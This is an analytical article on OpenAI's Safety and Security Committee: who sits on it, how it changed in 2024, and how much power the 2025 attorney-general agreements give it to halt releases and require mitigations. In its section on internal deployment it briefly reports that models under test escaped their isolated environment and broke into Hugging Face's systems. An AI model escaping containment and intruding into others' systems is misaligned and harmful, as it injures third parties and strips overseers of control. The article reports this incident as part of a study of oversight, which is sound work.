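# OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: its authority over model releases and its record

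## What is the Safety and Security Committee, and where does it sit in OpenAI?

The Safety and Security Committee consists of five board members of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit business. They do the committee's work part-time. Formally, they can stop OpenAI from releasing an AI model, even one that OpenAI's own risk rules would allow. OpenAI's board set the committee's authorities in 2024. OpenAI confirmed the power to halt releases in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when it restructured its for-profit business.

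It is harder to establish how often the committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He was testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quoted the trial transcript and noted that the public still lacks details of when and why the committee stepped in. The models' names are not public either.

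### The Foundation and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the valuable work people do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, to help expand its research and products, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit's activities, but dropped the idea after prompting from two state attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025).

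In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring, known as the recapitalization, that left two organizations. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation). The for-profit, which builds and sells the models, became OpenAI Group PBC (the company). In the agreements, the Foundation is abbreviated as "NFP," the company as "PBC" and the committee as "SSC."

A public benefit corporation (PBC) can earn profits for its shareholders, but its directors must also pursue a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI says its PBC has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission. That mission is the same as the Foundation's. The PBC's directors may therefore balance money against mission in most business decisions, but on safety and security the charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

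The company has the researchers, computers and models, while the Foundation gives grants and holds the controlling rights. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the Foundation's oversight duties. That may read too much into it, since Taylor had been asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research. Still, his answer fits OpenAI's structure, in which the committee sits in the Foundation but has to oversee work done almost entirely in the company.

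### Class N shares

The Foundation controls the company without owning most of it. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the equity, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then. Not For Private Gain estimated that it would be about 22 percent if the whole $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 came from newly issued shares. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

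In an ordinary corporation with one vote per share, a holder of that size could not choose the board alone. The Foundation can because it also holds a special class of stock, called Class N. According to paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* of October 27, 2025 (the California memorandum), as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up those shares.

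In paragraph 2, "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them. That paragraph alone therefore does not establish whether other shareholders could also vote a director out, though they could not choose the replacement.

Class N also carries a set of vetoes, which paragraph 7 lists. The company needs the Foundation's prior written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
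- change the part of its charter that states the mission;
- sell the business or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

These vetoes protect the Foundation's position at the top of OpenAI, but none of them concerns a particular model. If the Foundation's board disliked a planned release, it could use its Class N shares to replace the company's directors and wait for the new ones to change course, but that would be a slow and drastic response to a dispute over one product. The committee gives the Foundation a more direct way to intervene. The committee can require safety measures, and it is also supposed to have a contractual say over the company's actions on safety and security.

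The directors who must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions also sit on the board of the Foundation, one of the largest shareholders. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor presented the Foundation's stake as a virtue of the new structure, because the better the company does, the more the Foundation has to spend on philanthropy. For the same reason, a halted release could cost the Foundation money.

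### Who sits on the boards and the committee

The OpenAI Foundation's board had eight directors until July 2026, when the Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince would join its board and the company's. Of the ten directors, only Kolter had no seat on the company's board. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), became the eleventh director and joined the committee. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer at the company.

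| Foundation director | Known for | Company board | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair of both boards; chief executive of Sierra | Director | – |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director | – |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director | Member |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director | – |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer | Chair |
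| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director | Member |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | Director | – |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director | Member |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Director | – |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Director | – |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Observer | Member |

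The board columns are well documented. *Not For Private Gain* named the first ten directors, and the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, still counted eleven Foundation directors, two of whom did not sit on the company's board.

The evidence for the committee column is thinner, and some of it is older. OpenAI (2024) named D'Angelo and Seligman when it formed the committee in May 2024, and added Nakasone that June. All three stayed when the committee's role and membership changed later that year. In August 2026 Inside Philanthropy still described D'Angelo as a member, and the September announcement about Christiano confirmed Kolter as chair. The latest public evidence of Seligman's and Nakasone's membership dates from 2024.

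Nine of the eleven directors sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. *OpenAI Report Card* calls it a structural conflict of interest. Both descriptions can be true. If the Foundation's board considered using its Class N shares to remove the company's directors, nine of its eleven members would be considering their own removal.

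The committee has fewer ties to the company than the full board does, though the difference is smaller than its place in the nonprofit might suggest. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are dual directors, so three of its five members also help run the company whose releases they review. Before Christiano joined, it was three of four. The mission-only rule covers their decisions as committee members, but it governs how they reason, so outsiders have little chance of seeing whether they have followed it.

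### Why two state attorneys general have a say

American states make their attorneys general responsible for defending the interests of the people a charity exists to serve, who are usually too many and too scattered to do it themselves. A charity also has no shareholders, who in an ordinary company can sue the directors for squandering its money.

OpenAI answers to two state attorneys general because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice observed that OpenAI's are "all of humanity". A California statute on the supervision of charities makes that state's attorney general primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets and for holding charities to their founding documents. The statute also covers nonprofits from other states that do business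 or hold assets in California.

Such powers matter most in a restructuring like OpenAI's. When a charity moves its business into a for-profit company, it can lose out because it gets too little in return or because the new owners drift from its purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. She aimed to keep the safety mission ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control, and ensure it got a fair deal in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office conducted its own investigation for a year and a half, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

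The attorneys general had leverage because they could oppose the recapitalization. Jennings made her Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement) conditional on a list of commitments, including the committee's authority to halt releases. Bonta secured largely the same terms and told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. The committee already had the authority to halt releases before the negotiation. The California memorandum describes it as authority the committee "has and will continue to have", and traces the committee's authorities to a resolution that OpenAI's board passed in September 2024. The attorneys general obtained a written commitment from OpenAI, along with a promise that the Foundation and the company would put the committee's authority into a contract.

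The California memorandum gives Bonta's office some continuing power over OpenAI. A San Francisco court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission or a material cut in the Class N rights, and Bonta may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. Senior people from the company are to be available to his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The paragraph on meetings does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, which is a separate body.

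Neither attorney general approves models, but both have an interest in model safety because of the Foundation's charitable purpose. If the Foundation exists to make AGI benefit humanity, a company it controls fails that purpose by releasing dangerous systems. The attorneys general's influence is indirect and depends on their learning that something has gone wrong.

### Release, internal deployment and mitigation

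A release, which OpenAI also calls external deployment, makes a model available to people outside the company. It can be wide, as when every ChatGPT user gets a new model, or narrow, as when a few organizations get access first.

Internal deployment is the use of an unreleased model inside OpenAI, for example by an engineer who has it write code for the company's own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own tests and monitoring.

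Under the agreements, the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which includes work inside the company, but the strongest measure they name is halting a "release". A model can do harm before customers can use it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A power that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

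A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk a model poses. Some mitigations change who can use the model or what it will do for them, such as limiting access to vetted customers or blocking certain requests. Others protect the model itself, and more testing also counts. For GPT-6 Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, OpenAI's measures included restricted network access, extra monitoring and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned and that a thief would need to copy it. The agreements treat a halt as the strongest mitigation, so the committee can ask for lesser measures first. The two formal delays that Kolter described are less severe than a halt because OpenAI may still release a delayed model later.

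## How did the committee change between May and September 2024?

When OpenAI's board formed the committee on May 28, 2024, it could make recommendations to the full board but could not delay a model's release. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member. By September 16, he had left the committee, Kolter was its chair, and OpenAI had said publicly that the committee could delay a launch.

### The first committee

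Four directors led the original committee, according to OpenAI: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees joined them:

- Aleksander Madry, who ran preparedness (testing models for dangerous abilities);
- Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems;
- John Schulman, who ran alignment science;
- Matt Knight, who ran security;
- Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

OpenAI also planned to consult outsiders, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, but did not make them members.

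Critics objected to the committee's membership at once. Six of the nine members worked for OpenAI, while Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman sat on its board but were not employees. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024) described the panel as entirely insiders and reported that some observers expected little or no independent oversight from it. The title of IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) is more accurate about the membership. A bigger problem was that Madry, Weng and Knight ran much of the work that the committee was about to review.

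The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes and safeguards over 90 days and suggest improvements. It would then give its recommendations to the full board. After the board's review, OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted, "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security". OpenAI did not promise to publish any that the board rejected.

OpenAI announced the committee less than ten days after dissolving its Superalignment team, as Morris (2024) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Its two leaders, co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and he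 joined Anthropic, a competitor, on the day OpenAI announced the committee. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had announced her departure the week before, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024).

OpenAI had just started training its next frontier model, a successor to its most capable one. The company was therefore building a more powerful system while replacing the Superalignment team, which did technical research, with a review committee that had no research staff to continue that work.

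### What critics asked for

The committee gained two directors over the summer. Nakasone joined in June, and on August 8 OpenAI (2024) announced that Kolter would join both the board and the committee. Kolter mainly researched AI safety and robustness, and in 2023 his team had developed automated ways to bypass language models' safeguards. Taylor and Altman were still members, and the committee's job was still to make recommendations.

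In a letter dated July 22, 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four other U.S. senators asked whether OpenAI planned to bring independent experts into its governance, "such as in its safety and security committee". They also asked whether outsiders could test its models before release and whether the government would get early access to the next one. In his reply, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, cited the new committee and its ongoing review, according to a report carried by NDTV.

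Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) focused more on Altman himself. Their letter of August 8 cited press reports that his outside investments were worth at least $2.8 billion and included companies that did business with OpenAI. He held 7.6 percent of Reddit, whose share price rose when OpenAI made a deal to train its models on Reddit's content, adding $69 million to the value of his stake. He had also invested more than $1 million in Rain AI, a chip developer from which OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips. Warren and Trahan argued that being on both sides of such deals could strengthen his incentive to release products quickly "regardless of safety concerns".

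They asked whether anyone at OpenAI had required Altman to sell holdings or stay out of decisions. They also wanted a flowchart of the safety review showing who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule the veto. They cited reports of a past failure, in which Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 before OpenAI's internal safety board had approved it.

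Neither letter asked Altman to leave the committee, though the senators' question about independent experts came closest to requesting different members. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had left OpenAI's board after it fired and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, wanted governments to regulate AI. They wrote in the Economist in May 2024, as TIME later recounted, that self-regulation without external oversight would "end up unenforceable". Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, later proposed a middle course, in which corporate law would require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee.

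### What the 90-day review recommended

The 90 days ended in late August. On September 16, after the full board had reviewed the results, OpenAI published them in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The company grouped the committee's recommendations into five areas and said it was adopting them.

| Area | Already done or under way | Planned or under consideration |
|---|---|---|
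| Independent governance | Review of the o1 model by the committee and the board | Make the committee an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair |
| Security | Tighter limits on the flow of information inside OpenAI; more staff for round-the-clock security | Possibly an industry center for sharing intelligence on cyber threats |
| Transparency | System cards, the reports OpenAI publishes on a model's abilities and risks | Look for more ways to explain safety work |
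| Outside collaboration | Agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes; biology research with Los Alamos National Laboratory | Explore more independent testing |
| A single safety framework | Reorganized research, safety and policy teams | Write one framework with defined criteria for launches, which the committee would approve |

The commitments vary a lot in strength. "Look for more ways" and "explore more opportunities" are hard to break because OpenAI attached no number or date to them. The governance changes and the promise that the committee would approve launch criteria are specific. Approving the criteria could matter as much as the power to delay a launch, since a committee that helps set the criteria has less need to object when a model fails to meet them.

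Some of the plans answered questions from Congress. The agreements with the two government institutes partly provided the outside scrutiny that the senators wanted. Warren and Trahan had also asked whether the American institute could delay or halt a release. OpenAI did not say the institute would have that power, and described the agreements as collaboration on research into risks and standards.

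OpenAI adopted everything on its September list, but the list doesn't show whether the board refused other requests from the committee. The company had promised to disclose only adopted recommendations, and it published a summary organized by area rather than the committee's own report.

### The power to delay, and Altman's exit

OpenAI wrote in the announcement that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases". The committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches, "including having the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". This is the most important sentence in the announcement, but its exact meaning is unclear.

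This could mean that the committee and the board can each delay a release alone, or that they must act together. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, described the power as the committee's own. The California memorandum, signed thirteen months later, supports that reading, because paragraph 11 gives the authority to the committee without mentioning the full board. The board's resolution of September 15, the day before the announcement, could settle what the directors meant in 2024, but OpenAI has not published it.

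A delay "until safety concerns are addressed" implies that the release goes ahead once they are, but OpenAI did not say who decides when that has happened. It also did not define a "major" release, so it is unclear from the announcement alone which models would require a briefing.

By September 16 the committee had already reviewed one launch, that of o1, OpenAI's first model built to reason through a problem before answering. It looked at the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether o1 was fit for launch and at the results of the safety evaluations. OpenAI did not say what the committee concluded or whether it asked for changes. Since o1 was already out when OpenAI announced the new powers, the old committee, which could only advise and still included Altman, probably did the review. The review therefore shows that the committee was looking at particular models before the change, but it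 is weak evidence of how the committee would use a power to delay launches.

OpenAI gave no reason for Altman's exit. The announcement does not mention him, and his departure is apparent only from the list of members, which consists of Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. TIME connected it to the recommendation for independent governance, and Morris wrote that the removal was "seemingly" meant to address concerns about conflicts of interest. Both explanations are plausible, and the letter from Warren and Trahan makes the second more so, but they are the journalists' inferences. TIME described Altman as "stepping down", while Morris described a removal, and nothing OpenAI published establishes whether he left voluntarily.

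Altman's departure looks more like part of a general decision to separate the committee from both management and the board's leadership. A conflict of interest specific to him would not explain why Taylor, who was not an OpenAI executive, and the employees also left. Altman may well have supported the decision. OpenAI still listed him as a member on August 8, less than three weeks before the review period ended, so he probably took part in making the recommendation that led to his removal.

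### How much the exit changed

The new committee differed less from the old one than the word "independent" suggests. OpenAI added no new members. All four who remained had been on the committee in August, and Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI's Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) noted that they were already on OpenAI's board. The senators had asked about independent experts, and Kolter, who had joined the board five weeks before he became chair, came closest to being one.

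Altman did lose some influence, though. As a member, he could argue against a recommendation while the committee was working on it and again when it reached the full board. After he left the committee, it could form its view without him. The employees' departure from the committee may have mattered just as much, because the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security would no longer help judge their own departments. But the committee also lost expertise. Of the four members who stayed, only Kolter was an AI safety researcher, so the committee depended more on what others told it about a model.

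Altman also remained on the full board, having lost his seat in November 2023 and regained it in March 2024. If the committee and the board share the power to delay releases, he could vote on whether to hold back a product of the company he runs, though he would be one of several voters. OpenAI did not say in September whether he would sit out such a vote. Warren and Trahan had asked a similar question a month earlier. If the committee can act alone, his seat matters less, but he could still try to persuade the other directors.

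The committee is briefed on a model's safety results by "company leadership", who also want to launch the model. OpenAI said the committee would also receive regular reports on technical assessments and monitoring after release, and would have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. If a manager left out an awkward result, the committee might therefore hear about it from someone else. But those teams also work for the company, and management can reorganize them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in the Musk trial that she left at the end of 2024 after the company had disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI did not mention the committee having any staff of its own.

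The company's directors had run into this problem before. When the board fired Altman in 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work. In testimony played at the same trial, McCauley recalled that the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed". That board could dismiss the chief executive, a far stronger power than delaying a model, and it still doubted that it knew enough to make good decisions. Of the directors who voted to fire Altman, only D'Angelo went on to sit on the committee.

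## What may the committee do under the October 2025 agreements?

Paragraphs 8, 9 and 11 of the California memorandum set out the committee's power to require mitigations, halt releases and approve the company's actions on safety and security. The Delaware statement contains very similar terms. These terms go further than the power to delay launches that OpenAI announced in September 2024. It is hard to tell how much further, because neither the 2024 board consent nor the contract behind the approval right has been published.

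The memorandum is between the California Attorney General and the Foundation. The company is not a party, although the lawyer who signed for the Foundation worked for an OpenAI operating business. The Foundation therefore has to bind the company by other means. It relies on the company's charter for paragraph 8 and on a contract between the two organizations for paragraph 9. Paragraph 11, on halting releases, has no separate document attached.

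### Paragraph 8: only the mission counts

The mission-only rule in paragraph 8 requires the company's charter to bar the board from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" when it makes safety and security decisions. The words "any other interest" also exclude employees' jobs and customers' convenience, unless a director can connect them to the mission.

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a corporation's board in charge of its affairs unless the charter provides otherwise. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the mission-only rule is in Article III of the company's charter. The charter is public, so outsiders can check that the rule exists.

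The rule also covers "all actions and decisions" that the committee's members take in that role. The Foundation is a stockholder, so committee members should ignore how a halt would affect the value of its shares. Not For Private Gain raised a particular concern about the Foundation's warrant, which could bias the committee toward releasing models quickly because it pays off only if the share price rises steeply.

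Directors who follow the rule could still anger investors. Under the charter, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a company director, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman could lose a seat on the company's board that way but would stay on the committee, because it belongs to the Foundation.

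### Paragraph 9: the approval right

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the for-profit business, so a committee of the nonprofit's board could make the business comply without a contract. The company now has its own board with its own legal duties. Paragraph 9 is meant to preserve the committee's influence despite that separation.

Under the October 2025 agreements, the committee stays in the Foundation and keeps the authorities granted in the 2024 board consent. That was a unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director must agree to in writing instead of voting at a meeting. Altman was a director at the time, so he must have agreed to the authorities of the committee he was leaving.

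Paragraph 9 quotes one authority from the consent, "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the businesses it controls. This covers "model development and deployment". The word "including" before the quotation implies that the consent grants other authorities. Reviewing a company's practices is a modest power, closer to an auditor's than a regulator's, so any stronger power must come from the rest of the consent, the contract or paragraph 11.

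The contract requires the company and the Foundation to give the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The coalition Not For Private Gain considered such approval rights the most important improvement on the plan that OpenAI had dropped, but found the committee's powers either under-defined or defined in documents that the public cannot see.

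"Effective" here could simply mean that the right works. But lawyers also use the word for something that amounts to an approval right without being one in form, such as a duty to consult the committee and respect its objections. The reference to current practice doesn't help outsiders choose between these meanings, because OpenAI has published little about that practice.

The Foundation must promptly give the contract and any material amendments to Bonta's office. California can therefore compare the contract with the promise, but the public cannot. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it was still in place. The coalition presumed OpenAI was complying with paragraph 9 and asked it to publish the relevant language of the contract and the 2024 board consent, repeating a request from November 2025.

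### Paragraph 11: mitigations and halts

Paragraph 11, the clearest of the three, confirms the committee's authority to require mitigations, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Those thresholds are the levels of danger at which OpenAI's own rules call for stronger safeguards or a stop.

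The most important verb is "require", because management must adopt any safeguard the committee requires, even one it disagrees with. The term "AI systems" extends this power beyond the model to the product built around it, such as an agent that combines a model with tools and access to someone's accounts.

The clause on thresholds lets the committee demand more than OpenAI's rules do. Paragraph 11 does not cover cases where the committee wants to release a model that the rules forbid, so it gives the committee no power to be more lenient.

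Paragraph 11 also sets no standard of evidence. The committee does not have to show that harm is likely, or explain its decision to anyone. The paragraph sets no time limit on a halt and no procedure for lifting one. This gives the committee a lot of discretion, but it could make a halt harder to defend, because if a manager disagreed, the committee could not point to a test that the model had failed.

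### The Delaware statement

The Delaware counterparts are paragraphs 6, 7 and 9. Their numbers are two lower because the California memorandum has extra paragraphs on OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in that state. Not For Private Gain compared the agreements clause by clause and found a Delaware parallel for each of the three paragraphs, including the approval right.

The Delaware and California agreements may word the mission-only rule slightly differently. The California memorandum has "PBC Board", but Not For Private Gain, citing both agreements, quoted the rule with "PBC directors", which is probably Delaware's wording. "PBC directors" makes it a little clearer that the duty falls on each director personally, but the practical difference is small because a board can only consider something through its directors.

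In its press release summarizing Jennings's terms, the Delaware Department of Justice called the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues" and listed its powers to oversee practices, require mitigations and halt releases. It did not mention the approval right or the 2024 board consent. The omission may mean nothing in a press release, but someone who read only this summary would think the committee intervenes when it objects, and would not learn that the company might need its approval.

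### From recommending to halting

The descriptions of the committee's power changed considerably in the seventeen months between its creation and the agreements.

| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | OpenAI announcement | OpenAI announcement | California memorandum |
| What the committee does | Recommends | Oversees launches; can delay them | Oversees and reviews; approves; requires mitigations; can halt releases |
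| Who decides | The full board | The committee, "along with the full board" | The committee |
| What the power covers | OpenAI's safety processes and safeguards | Model launches | Safety and security in "model development and deployment"; release of "models or AI systems" |
| When it ends | Not applicable | When "safety concerns are addressed" | No end stated |

The October 2025 wording is the strongest, but the memorandum presents the authority as one the committee already had, and OpenAI says the committee is continuing "its current role". If that is accurate, the committee could already halt releases in September 2024, although OpenAI publicly described this as a power to delay them.

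It is also possible that the attorneys general obtained a stronger power, and that presenting it as a continuation of existing authority made the concession look smaller. The 2024 board consent would show whether the power was new. If the consent already let the committee halt releases, rather than only delay them, the agreements mainly made an existing power harder to remove.

### Is approval needed before each release?

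If the committee receives a model's test results and does nothing, OpenAI can release the model unless the agreements require the committee's approval. This matters a lot because the committee's members are part-time directors, who may be slow, unsure or divided. The committee had four members when OpenAI signed the agreements, so it could have split evenly. A tie would have blocked a release that needed approval, but not one that the committee had to vote to halt.

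The word "approval" in paragraph 9 suggests that the company must wait for permission, and releasing a powerful model is an action relating to safety and security on any ordinary understanding of those words. But paragraph 7 has stricter language, requiring the Foundation's "prior written approval" for six listed actions, such as changing the company's mission. Paragraph 9 does not require the approval to be prior or written, and it does not list the actions that need it.

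A rule that covered every release would also be impractical, since OpenAI often makes small changes to its products. In September 2024 it promised to brief the committee only on "major model releases". The memorandum does not include the word "major", but the contract may well have a similar limit if it follows earlier practice.

Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release. As Not For Private Gain quoted him, the committee had sometimes asked for more data "prior to final review". But a final review is not necessarily an approval, and he said the committee had "requested" delays, which is weaker than requiring them. Most plausibly, major launches need the committee's approval and it can intervene in other launches, but the contract would settle this.

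### Can the committee stop training or internal use?

The halt in paragraph 11 applies to a "release". In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025, host Rob Wiblin guessed that the committee could "probably also prevent training" it thought was dangerous. His guest Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statements, did not address this.

Paragraph 11 partly supports Wiblin's guess. Pausing a training run lowers risk, so it could count as a mitigation. But the phrase "up to and including" makes halting a release the strongest measure available. The company could argue that stopping a model's development is more drastic than holding back a finished model, and so exceeds what paragraph 11 allows.

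The committee would have a better argument under paragraph 9. The approval right covers safety and security actions "as described above", and the preceding description refers to both development and deployment. Training is part of development, and OpenAI itself calls the internal use of its models "internal deployment". Under that reading, the company would need the committee's approval for a dangerous training run or for giving an unreleased model access to internal systems.

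However, paragraph 9 refers to "processes and practices", so the company could accept that the committee approves its general rules for training and still start each run without asking the committee. Not For Private Gain reads the agreements more broadly. It said the attorneys general meant them to cover decisions such as how OpenAI would test and supervise its unreleased models before the Hugging Face break-in.

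The contract would show whether the committee approves rules, individual runs or both. The 2024 board consent might also help answer this, because the phrase "development and deployment" comes from it.

### Who decides what counts as safety and security?

The memorandum does not define "safety and security". Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that there is "at least an argument" that the committee decides for itself what falls within its remit. Wiblin pointed out that there would then be "almost no limit" to the constraints it could place on releases.

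The text gives Whitmer's argument some support. Paragraph 8 applies the mission-only rule to everything members do on the committee, and Not For Private Gain reads this as part of the definition of safety and security issues. On that reading, whatever the committee takes up becomes a safety and security issue. Paragraph 11 also does not limit the kinds of harm a mitigation may address.

Paragraph 8 governs what directors may consider, not what the committee may decide. It covers safety and security issues across "the OpenAI enterprise", while paragraph 9 concerns only the development and deployment of models. An issue could therefore fall under paragraph 8's mission-only rule without needing the committee's approval.

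OpenAI could treat its contract with the Pentagon, reported in February 2026, as a commercial agreement, a security issue for its board or a deployment that the committee must approve. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the contract. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interpreted "safety and security" in either paragraph.

The company and the Foundation may have defined the phrase in their contract, or agreed on who resolves disagreements about it. Private assurances to the attorney general would not be enough, because paragraph 25 of the memorandum excludes understandings outside its text. If the contract is vague too, a dispute about the committee's remit would probably go first to two boards that share nine directors.

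### Can the full Foundation board overrule the committee?

Paragraph 11 does not provide for an appeal to the full board, which favors the committee. But the 2024 board consent could contain one, and OpenAI's phrase "along with the full board" makes that a real possibility. Paragraph 9 carries over the authorities granted in the consent, so any limits on them would probably carry over too.

Even without a right of appeal, the full board has ways to prevail over the committee. Under Delaware law, a board committee gets its powers from the board, so the directors could try to rewrite those powers or change the committee's membership. Paragraph 8 allows for a "successor committee". The Foundation agreed that the committee will keep its authority, and it must notify Bonta's office before materially changing that authority. But the directors could argue that reversing one decision doesn't change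 the committee's authority.

The Foundation's directors would also be under a different rule, paragraph 5, which requires them to further the mission and to act with loyalty and care. Paragraph 8 covers the company's board and the members of the committee but does not name the Foundation's full board. A director who wanted to overrule a halt could argue that the company's revenue serves the mission by helping to pay for the Foundation's grants. Paragraph 8 seems to rule out that argument for committee members, since it excludes the financial interests of stockholders.

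The 2024 board consent is the document most likely to settle whether the full board can overrule the committee. The contract might also settle this, if it requires the company to follow the committee's decisions only until the Foundation's board instructs it otherwise.

### A chatbot below every threshold

Suppose OpenAI is about to release a new chatbot. It gives little help with biological weapons, hacking or AI research, and it is below every risk threshold in OpenAI's rules. But in early tests, some users talk to it for hours a day and withdraw from their friends. The committee fears that the chatbot will harm the mental health of many more people.

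The committee would first need evidence. Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the company has to provide, without charge, the research, models and staff that the Foundation reasonably requires. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The paragraph does not mention the committee, but Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the committee should in theory be able to call on the company's employees this way. The committee could ask them how common the heavy use is and whether those users were already unwell.

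The thresholds would not prevent the committee from acting, because paragraph 11 applies even when they would permit release. It is less clear whether mental health falls under "safety and security". In paragraph 12, OpenAI commits to keep reducing "risks to teens and others" from AI. The committee could cite this as evidence that the parties saw harm to users as a safety matter. The company could reply that the drafters dealt with such harm in a separate paragraph because it was not the committee's job.

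The committee has the better argument, because psychological harm to users is a safety problem in the ordinary sense and paragraph 11 does not limit which harms mitigations may address. The example is also plausible. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has faced lawsuits alleging that its protections for minors are inadequate, including one from Florida's attorney general.

If the committee is right about its remit, it could start with measures short of a halt, such as requiring the company to limit long conversations, keep minors out or run a longer trial. The mission-only rule would prevent the company's directors from objecting to these measures on financial grounds. The directors could still argue that the chatbot would comfort more people than it harmed, so delaying it would hurt humanity.

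If the committee then split or put off its decision, the company could launch unless the contract required the committee's approval.

The harm might also become clear only after launch. "Halting the release" most naturally means preventing a launch, so the company could argue that it was too late for the committee to halt it. But paragraph 11 does not limit mitigations to the period before launch, and paragraph 9 covers deployment. The committee could therefore have a strong case for requiring new safeguards on a chatbot already in use. Its case for ordering the company to withdraw the chatbot would be weaker, unless the contract or the 2024 board consent gives it that power.

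## How does a model reach the committee before release?

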